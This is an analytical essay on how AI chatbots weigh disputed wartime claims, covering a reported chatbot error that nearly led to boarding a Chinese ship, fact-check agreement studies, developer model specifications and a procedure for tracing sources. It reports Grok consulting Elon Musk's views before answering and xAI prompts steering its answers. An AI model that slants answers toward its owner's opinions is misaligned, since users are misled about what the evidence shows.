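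An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications and misidentified the cargo, according to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026). The analyst then used AI again to write up the findings as a standard intelligence report.

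The second use of AI probably made the mistake harder to notice. An officer who reads that a chatbot identified nuclear components will ask for the evidence, but the same claim in the usual format looks like a trained analyst's conclusion and can pass from office to office with no sign of its origin. Officials found the error only when they examined the underlying intelligence shortly before the planned boarding, and they had to trace the claim to its source while military aircraft were already in the air.

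Several other outlets covered the story, all relying on CNN. Schuler's article appeared on the shipping site gCaptain the same day as CNN's, and The Straits Times ran AFP's version as *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The technology sites Engadget and Slashdot followed, as did China's state-run Global Times. AFP tried to check the story by asking US Central Command for comment, but it got no immediate answer and added no new evidence.

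Details of the story changed as outlets retold it. The long extract from CNN in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) says that armed personnel were preparing to board the ship. Engadget's summary in *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* (Campbell, 2026) says that the United States "nearly attacked" it. CNN attributed the remark that the report "almost started a war" to one source, but the Global Times article *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) attributed it to CNN's "sources". The Straits Times' description for search engines says an analyst misidentified the cargo, while the article says a chatbot did. A retrieval system that read only the description would miss the chatbot's part in the error.

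An AI system should therefore treat all these articles as one report by CNN. CNN's four sources may not be independent witnesses either. Two of them described the preparations for boarding, and one of those two and a third source said that aircraft were in the air. They could all have known this at first hand, or some could have heard it from colleagues. The Pentagon didn't respond to CNN, which could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. The story is credible, but the public evidence for it consists of anonymous testimony.

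### Why collected failures give no error rate

These cases don't show how often chatbots are wrong about wars. BOOM wrote about Grok's answers because they were wrong, and Full Fact doesn't say how many correct answers it received. Even a very accurate chatbot will produce a long list of errors if it is asked enough questions.

*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) examined 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests that X users sent to the AI services Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. Even if 99% of the answers had been right, nearly 17,000 would have been wrong, giving fact-checkers many examples to cite.

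The researchers compared the two chatbots' ratings of the same posts. They also compared the chatbots with human fact-checkers on a sample of 100 posts.

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Grok and Perplexity on X | 52.6% |
| Grok on X and human fact-checkers | 54.5% |
| Perplexity on X and human fact-checkers | 57.7% |
| Human fact-checkers with one another | 64.0% |

The human fact-checkers often disagreed with one another too, and many disagreements were matters of degree, so Grok's 54.5% doesn't mean that it was wrong nearly half the time. One chatbot called a post true and the other called it false in only 13.6% of cases, and about a third of cases showed milder differences. But both chatbots agreed with the fact-checkers significantly less often than the fact-checkers agreed among themselves. Versions of Grok that the researchers reached through the developers' interface did better,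 and their agreement rate did not differ significantly from the human rate.

The answers also influence what people believe. *@Grok Is This True?* also reports an experiment with 1,592 Americans in which reading the chatbots' fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. A wrong answer about a school strike could presumably mislead people just as effectively.

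Readers can learn little from averages like these about the first hours after an attack, because questions asked in those hours make up a small share of the total. Bobek and colleagues studied a random sample of 169,137 exchanges with Grok from March to May 2025. War was a topic in 9.5% of the exchanges, and users asked Grok to verify something in 17.8% of requests. If users asked for verification about as often on war as on other topics, fewer than 2% of exchanges were attempts to verify a claim about a war. If 9.5% of a sample of 100 fact-checked posts were about war, that would be nine or ten posts, with perhaps only one or two from the day of the event.

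If few questions are about new war footage, a chatbot can do badly on them with little effect on its overall accuracy. Suppose, with invented figures, that 95% of questions are about settled matters, and the chatbot answers 90% of them correctly. The other 5% are about new war footage, and it answers 40% of those correctly. Its overall accuracy is 87.5%. If its accuracy on war footage halves to 20%, its overall accuracy falls by only one percentage point, to 86.5%.

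Indicator's *Who gets grokked the most* advises against trusting a single Grok answer about fast-moving news or pictures of conflict, but accepts that the chatbot may answer most questions correctly. Both points are consistent with the evidence. To measure the risk in war, researchers would need to randomly sample wartime posts, collect every answer about them and score each by how long after the event the chatbot gave it. DFRLab's count of answers about the airport comes closest, but it covers only one video.

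## Rules for weighing the evidence and wording the answer

A fair test of chatbots in wartime would need a standard for a good answer. When a ministry says its army has taken a village and a resident says it hasn't, a chatbot could side with the more established source, give the resident's account extra weight to offset their low standing, quote both without choosing, or estimate how likely it is that the army took the village. People have defended all four rules, and each fails in some cases.

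### Defer to established institutions

Most people rely on institutions for most of what they believe about distant wars, and this usually works well. Courts, UN investigators, news agencies and monitoring groups can interview witnesses in their own language and compare accounts. They also publish corrections, and their reputations suffer when they are wrong. A chatbot can't telephone the resident. If it overrules a careful monitor after reading a few web pages, the chatbot is more likely to be wrong than the monitor.

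The rule doesn't settle which institutions to trust, though, since a defence ministry is also an established institution. Limiting the rule to bodies outside the war removes that problem, but those bodies often have no findings in the first days, and some events never reach them. They can also repeat a witness's error. Amnesty International gave the incubator story its authority in December 1990, and anyone who deferred to Amnesty was in effect deferring to the people who had persuaded it. Deference works best months after an event, when several institutions have investigated it separately.

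### Give weight to witnesses whom institutions discount

In her 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice*, the English philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term *testimonial injustice* for cases where prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker too little credit. Her main example is Tom Robinson, the black defendant in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, whom a white jury disbelieves despite the evidence. The jury wrongly convicts Robinson, and Fricker argues that it also wrongs him by refusing to treat him as someone who can know things and tell them to others.

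Prejudice can change the answer about the village. Suppose a newsroom thinks people like the resident will say anything, and so puts the chance that she would falsely deny a capture at 0.50 instead of 0.15. Given the ministry's announcement and her denial, the probability of capture is then 60% instead of 31%. A language model can produce the same result without holding a prejudice in Fricker's sense. Whatever the reason, most of the models Schuster and colleagues tested gave government offices more weight than private individuals.

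Fricker asks hearers to correct for their prejudice, which is different from giving a disadvantaged speaker extra credit. In the village example, the correction takes the figure from 0.50 back to 0.15 and no lower. A system that gave every overlooked witness extra credit would be easy to exploit, because an army or a public relations firm could look for witnesses who seemed overlooked. It would also work poorly when residents on opposite sides of a front line contradicted one another, since institutions may have ignored them all.

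### Saeed Ismail and the cost of reflexive doubt

People also dismiss witnesses because they have learned to distrust pictures. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) describes how this affected Saeed Ismail, a 22-year-old from northern Gaza who was raising money online to feed his family. In May 2025 he posted a photograph of himself asking for help. The owner of an anonymous Bluesky account with more than 20,000 followers noticed the words "pealistic" and "spfcation" on his blanket, according to Gizmodo's *The Rise of AI Is Making Life Even Harder for Real People*. Image generators often garble lettering, so the owner suspected that Ismail was AI-generated.

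Ismail's mother had bought the blanket at a market before the war. He posted more photographs and a video of it, but people kept calling him a fake. Gizmodo's reporter confirmed that he was real by checking his identity card and holding a video call in which he walked around the room and showed the view from his window. The accuser deleted the claim but remained sceptical, and declined to give Gizmodo his name.

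He did offer a good explanation of how he might have gone wrong. He said that someone who spends all day looking at pictures that are half synthetic starts to assume that half of all pictures are. Suppose, with invented figures, that garbled lettering appears in 20% of AI-generated pictures of this kind and 5% of genuine ones, since cheap textiles often carry misspelled English. The lettering then has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of a fake. It would raise the probability that a picture is fake from 50% to 80% if half of such pictures were fake, but only from 5% to 17% if one in twenty were.

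The same man had doubted a photograph of a woman in Gaza whose sandals had nonsense English on them. He then found the sandals in a Libyan shop's listing from June 2022, before image generators were widely available. The photograph also shows the woman's ten-year-old son with his leg in plaster. She told Gizmodo that an Israeli drone had shot him in the foot.

Some suspicion is reasonable. Bluesky told Gizmodo that it had found individuals running hundreds of accounts, some of them to exploit sympathy for people in crises. But an AI system that is suspicious of a claim should check it, and should drop the suspicion if the check resolves it.

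Alimardani and Rigot connect cases like Ismail's with the *liar's dividend*, a 2018 term for the advantage that convincing fakes give anyone who wants to dismiss real evidence. In April 2024, someone used AI to add a third leg to a genuine photograph of an injured man at Gaza's Al Shifa Hospital, and people circulated the altered version as proof that pictures of Palestinian victims were artificial. ISD's *How the specter of AI has distracted from the reality* describes users who dismissed authentic footage of casualties in Gaza and others who dismissed evidence of Hamas's attack on 7 October 2023.

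Doubt can also put people in physical danger, even when they have good reason to distrust the source. Alimardani and Rigot write that during the bombing of Iran in June 2025, some Iranians were so used to their government's lies that they assumed it was exaggerating the deaths. Many also distrusted Israel's evacuation warnings, which were often vague and arrived alongside fake alerts.

Distrust of a speaker can also lead people to doubt the wrong claim. In May 2025, a video showed Palestinians cheering at an aid site run by the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, a group backed by the United States and Israel. Critics called it AI-generated, but Hany Farid found no sign of that. Alimardani and Rigot conclude that the footage was real but its message, that Palestinians welcomed the foundation, was deceptive. A chatbot would need to assess separately whether the footage was real and whether its message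 was true.

### Attribute each claim and give no verdict

News agencies often report only who said what, as in "the ministry said" and "a resident denied". Those sentences are accurate whoever turns out to be right, and they leave the judgement to the reader. That matters more for a chatbot than for a newspaper, because one model answers millions of people and may give all of them the same wrong verdict.

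However, attribution lets a party to a war create a dispute by issuing a statement. If a ministry knows that every denial will be reported as "accounts differ", it has a reason to deny everything. The result is *false balance*, where an answer gives two claims equal standing although the evidence clearly favours one. One reader commenting on the LessWrong post *On OpenAI's Model Spec* calls vague both-sidesism a common habit of institutions that don't want to look biased, and recommends that models separate factual claims from value judgements. In the village, attribution suits the value judgement that soldiers "liberated" anyone better than it suits the factual question of who holds the crossroads.

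Declining to give a probability loses more accuracy when there is more evidence. The *Brier score* measures the error in a probability as the square of its distance from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose a reader takes "accounts differ" to mean 50%. Her score is then always 0.25. If the evidence supports 31%, and events like this happen 31% of the time, stating 31% would average about 0.21, which is only slightly better. If both figures were 8%, stating 8% would average about 0.07, which is much better.

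Sometimes nobody can tell which account is right, as with the two unsourced birth dates, and a system should then say so. But it should say so only after examining the evidence, not whenever two parties disagree.

### Trace the evidence and state a probability

The last rule is to find out where each report came from, judge how much it should count and tell the user how likely the claim is. The system can then use reports from both the ministry and the resident without committing in advance to believing either. A user who knows that the resident moved away last year can say so, and the system can revise its estimate.

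The main objection is that the numbers are partly guesses. The village figure falls from 31% to 23% if the resident would falsely deny a capture with probability 0.10, and rises to 47% if that probability is 0.30. A chatbot could also produce a precise percentage without having traced anything, and users would probably trust it too much. Rounding the figure and naming the assumption that matters most reduce this problem but don't remove it.

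The table applies the four rules to a ministry's false announcement, a planted witness and a massacre without footage.

| Rule | Volnoye, 2026: false announcement of a capture | Nayirah, 1990: witness coached by a PR firm | Axum, 2020: no footage of the killings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defer to institutions | Repeats the claim if the ministry counts as one | Believes her once Amnesty cites her | Waits for Amnesty's report the next year |
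| Correct for discounted witnesses | No help, as no witness is available | Probably believes her at once | Takes the survivors seriously |
| Attribute, with no verdict | "Russia's ministry says it took the village" | "A volunteer says she saw it" | "Survivors blame Eritrean troops, whose presence both governments deny" |
| Trace and estimate | Finds one interested source and no confirmation: unlikely | Asks who chose her, and gives her account little weight if nobody will say | Finds many accounts and signs of new graves: very likely |

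Tracing gives the best answer in all three columns, but only if the system does it. Nothing a system could have read in October 1990 would have revealed who Nayirah was, so a careful system could at most have pointed out that her identity was missing. Tracing also depends on the other rules. Someone has to correct the low weight that models give to private individuals, institutions supply most of the checked facts, and an answer still has to attribute what it reports.

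### What developers tell their models

AI developers publish some of the rules they give their models, and these rules lean in different directions.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its model Claude to behave, comes closest to the fourth rule. It says Claude should match its confidence to the evidence and reasoning, even when that conflicts with an official body's position. It condemns "epistemic cowardice", defined as giving deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy or placate people, and warns that an unhelpful answer is not automatically safe. It also forbids misleading people with selective emphasis or technically true statements. An answer about Bucha that described the deaths but left out who caused them could mislead people in this way.

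But the constitution also makes balanced perspectives on controversial topics the default, and it contains no method for weighing a witness's account against a ministry's. It mentions how to weight search results of differing reliability as an example of guidance Anthropic might write separately, and says some such guidance may never be widely published. On its website, Anthropic calls the constitution the final authority on its vision for Claude but concedes that Claude may not always live up to it. Claude Sonnet 5 presented a fifth of the contested claims in GDI's test as true.

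OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the headings of the February 2025 version, which include "Assume an objective point of view" and "Do not lie". Under the first heading, OpenAI told the assistant to use evidence, with citations where feasible, and to give each view attention in proportion to its support. This rules out false balance but leaves open how to measure support. A model that measured it by the number of pages would favor the ministry's account. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI said it wanted answers to politically sensitive questions to be thoughtful and not promote an agenda.

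OpenAI last revised the document on 18 August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the revision clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and adds a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. Both changes matter for questions about war. A user who asks why Ukraine bombed a monastery that Russia had shelled is relying on a false premise, and a model that can't open a video should say so before discussing what the video shows. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes the evaluations OpenAI uses to test whether its models follow the document.

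xAI publishes some of the instructions, called system prompts, that Grok receives before each conversation. In July 2025 it told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased", as PolitiFact reported. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, described the complaints that followed. An unofficial copy of the prompt for the next model, *GROK 4 NEW Jul 13 2025* (2025), extends the presumption of bias to users of X. It also tells Grok to search for sources representing all parties on controversial questions, and to support politically incorrect claims with empirical evidence "rather than anecdotal claims".

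These instructions work badly for the village. A blanket presumption of bias applies equally to a newspaper that sent a reporter and one that copied the ministry's account. A model searching for "all parties" will find the spokesmen of two armies more easily than a resident who belongs to neither. It could also easily classify her account as an anecdote, although the best reporting on the village would consist of first-hand observation.

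xAI soon changed the prompt again, after users noticed Grok searching for Elon Musk's opinions before answering. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the new line, which required answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Published prompts are also an incomplete guide to what a model is told. Willison noticed that one instruction xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts that month had never appeared in the published files. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, other prompts told Grok to distrust mainstream media or to avoid repeating official sources. Since xAI can rewrite a prompt quickly and cheaply, the 2025 wording is a poor guide to what Grok receives today.

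### Two tests of remedies

Better evidence may help a model more than better rules. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a study, led by Stanford researcher Matthew DeVerna, that tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on more than 6,000 political claims. Each model predicted which of six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", PolitiFact's fact-checkers had given each claim. The researchers scored the answers with macro F1, a measure of accuracy that counts all six ratings equally and has a maximum of 1.

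Without outside help, the models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. Reasoning before answering added only 0.06 on average. Web search helped OpenAI's models moderately, while Google's often failed to find useful pages. The researchers then built a database of summaries of PolitiFact's articles and gave each model the most relevant ones. The best score with these summaries was 0.90, compared with 0.27 for the same setup without them.

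The database consisted of summaries of PolitiFact's own verdicts, so the models had access to the answers they were being tested on. In effect, the study tested whether they would defer to an institution that had already checked the claims. The result is still useful because it shows that models will follow a good fact-check if a search retrieves it. It is much weaker evidence of how they would handle claims about a village where nobody has written one, and the researchers expect worse results on breaking news.

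The second remedy is to have AI write corrections while a claim is still spreading. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) describes an AI system that wrote 1,614 Community Notes on X between November 2025 and January 2026. One model searched the web and X for evidence, and another decided whether the evidence justified a note and, if so, wrote it. The researchers compared these notes with 1,332 that people had written on the same posts. X shows a note publicly only if users who usually disagree with one another rate it helpful.

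| Measure | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Rated helpful by left-leaning users | 80% | 68% |
| Rated helpful by users in the centre | 90% | 77% |
| Rated helpful by right-leaning users | 73% | 67% |
| Reached public display | 13% | 18% |

The AI notes got better ratings from all three groups, yet fewer of them reached the public. X lets AI systems write notes only about posts that enough users have already flagged, so these notes tended to arrive later and collect fewer ratings, which X's formula penalises. Among notes with at least 30 ratings, the two kinds reached the public about equally often.

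A helpful rating doesn't measure accuracy. In a war, users on opposite sides may both reject a true note about an atrocity, and a note that offends nobody may leave out the most important fact. The AI notes that reached the public typically took more than seven hours to appear, and they had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content. They cited Reuters about five times as often as human notes did, but cited posts on X less than a quarter as often. This sourcing would usually make them more reliable, except when the only witness has posted on X and no news agency has contacted her.

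### Separating likelihood from confidence

After weighing the evidence, a system still has to state both how likely a claim is to be true and how confident it is in that judgment. American intelligence agencies address this in Intelligence Community Directive 203, a set of standards for analysts first adopted in 2007, after the agencies' mistaken assessments of Iraq's weapons. The 2015 version assigns a range of probabilities to each term for likelihood.

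| Probability | Words |
|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance, remote |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely, highly improbable |
| 20–45% | Unlikely, improbable |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance |
| 55–80% | Likely, probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely, highly probable |
| 95–99% | Almost certain, nearly certain |

*Likelihood* is how probable the event is. *Confidence* is how well the sources and reasoning support the analyst's judgement of that probability. Anyone who has examined a fair coin can say with high confidence that the chance of heads is 50%. If nobody has heard anything about a village, an analyst might also put the chance that an army has taken it at 50%, but with very low confidence, because a single phone call could change the estimate.

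The directive forbids analysts to put a degree of likelihood and a level of confidence in the same sentence. Readers can easily misread "We have high confidence that a capture is unlikely" as meaning that a capture is almost impossible. It is clearer to write that a capture is unlikely and explain in another sentence how good the evidence is.

Samet's captains disagreed widely about what the words in the Admiralty scale meant, and chatbot users have no training in either system. An answer should therefore give a rough number along with the word.

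### A procedure

A system could apply the fourth rule in a few searches by following the steps below. They use the version of the village example in which all forty articles copied the ministry.

1. **Split the claim.** "The army has taken the village" could mean that soldiers entered it, that they control it or that they are still there. A patrol that drove through would make the first true and the other two false. The ministry and the resident may not even disagree.
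2. **Trace each report to its first teller.** The system should search in the local language and with the local spelling as well as the user's. Here, every article leads back to the ministry's announcement.
3. **Count independent reports.** There is one report of a capture and one denial. Where copying is uncertain, the system should assume it unless a reporter describes being there.
4. **Judge access and interest.** The ministry gains from announcing a success, and the resident may not see the far side of the village. If someone put her forward, the system needs to know who.
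5. **Look for physical evidence.** A geolocated video or a satellite image could settle the matter. If there is none, the system should ask whether anyone could have recorded the event and published it by now.
6. **State what is unknown.** The most useful gap to name is the one that would change the answer, such as who holds the crossroads.
7. **Date the answer.** It should give the time of the latest evidence as well as the time of the search, because a search on Thursday may find nothing newer than Monday.

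This procedure is for disputed events, not for simple factual questions such as the capital of a country. A system can stop early if independent investigators have already settled the question.

### The answer about the village

With one announcement and one denial, the probability of capture is 31%. That could become:

> The army has probably not taken the village, but the evidence is thin. The defence ministry announced the capture on Monday morning. About forty news sites report it, but all of them rely on the ministry. A resident told a local reporter on Monday afternoon that the village had not been captured. No independent footage or satellite images are available yet. I roughly estimate a 30% chance that the army has taken the village, and one more first-hand account could change that considerably. The latest evidence is from Monday at 4 p.m. local time, and I searched on Monday at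 9 p.m.

The answer opens with the verdict, since many readers will stop there. It mentions the forty articles only to explain why their number doesn't matter. It rounds 31% to 30%, because the underlying figures are too uncertain to support the extra digit.

On Tuesday a second resident, from another street, also says there has been no capture. If he looked for himself and is as reliable as the first, his denial has the same likelihood ratio of about 0.19. Multiplying the previous odds of capture, about 0.45 to 1, by 0.19 gives about 0.08 to 1, a probability of about 8%. In the directive's terms, the capture has gone from "unlikely" to "very unlikely", even if another hundred sites have copied the ministry's claim overnight.

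If he was as likely to be repeating his neighbour as to have looked for himself, the figure is about 22%. The answer also depends on whether both residents were describing the same day. If the army took the village on Tuesday afternoon, both could have been right when they spoke.

### Witnesses whom an answer could identify

The details that make a witness believable can also reveal who she is. Suppose the village has 300 people, and an answer mentions three unrelated facts about the resident, each true of one person in ten. On average, fewer than one other villager would fit all three, so an army that wanted to punish her could identify her without knowing her name.

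A chatbot can make a witness easier to identify by combining pages. One article may give her street, another her job and an old post her surname, though no journalist published them together. If a reporter has withheld a name, a chatbot should not restore it from other sources. It can use the details to weigh her account and then print only what the reader needs, such as "a resident who said she could see the main road". Anthropic's constitution lets Claude withhold information that would be hazardous to third parties.

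Safety also limits how much proof a system can expect from a witness. Ismail showed Gizmodo his identity card and the view from his window, which someone hiding from soldiers can't safely do. During Iran's crackdown on protesters in January 2026, a woman whom Alimardani and Rigot call Shahla watched cleaners wash blood from the streets of her neighbourhood in Tehran. She took no pictures because security forces were nearby, and guards at checkpoints were detaining people who had protest footage on their phones. Photographs that reached WITNESS from Shiraz showed only blood on a pavement, because lifting the phone higher would have been dangerous.

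A system that marked those photographs down for showing no landmark would penalise people for protecting themselves. Alimardani and Rigot recommend apps such as Proofmode and Tella, which let witnesses encrypt recordings and control the identifying data attached to them. An investigator could then check the time and place in private, and a chatbot could report the check without publishing the coordinates.
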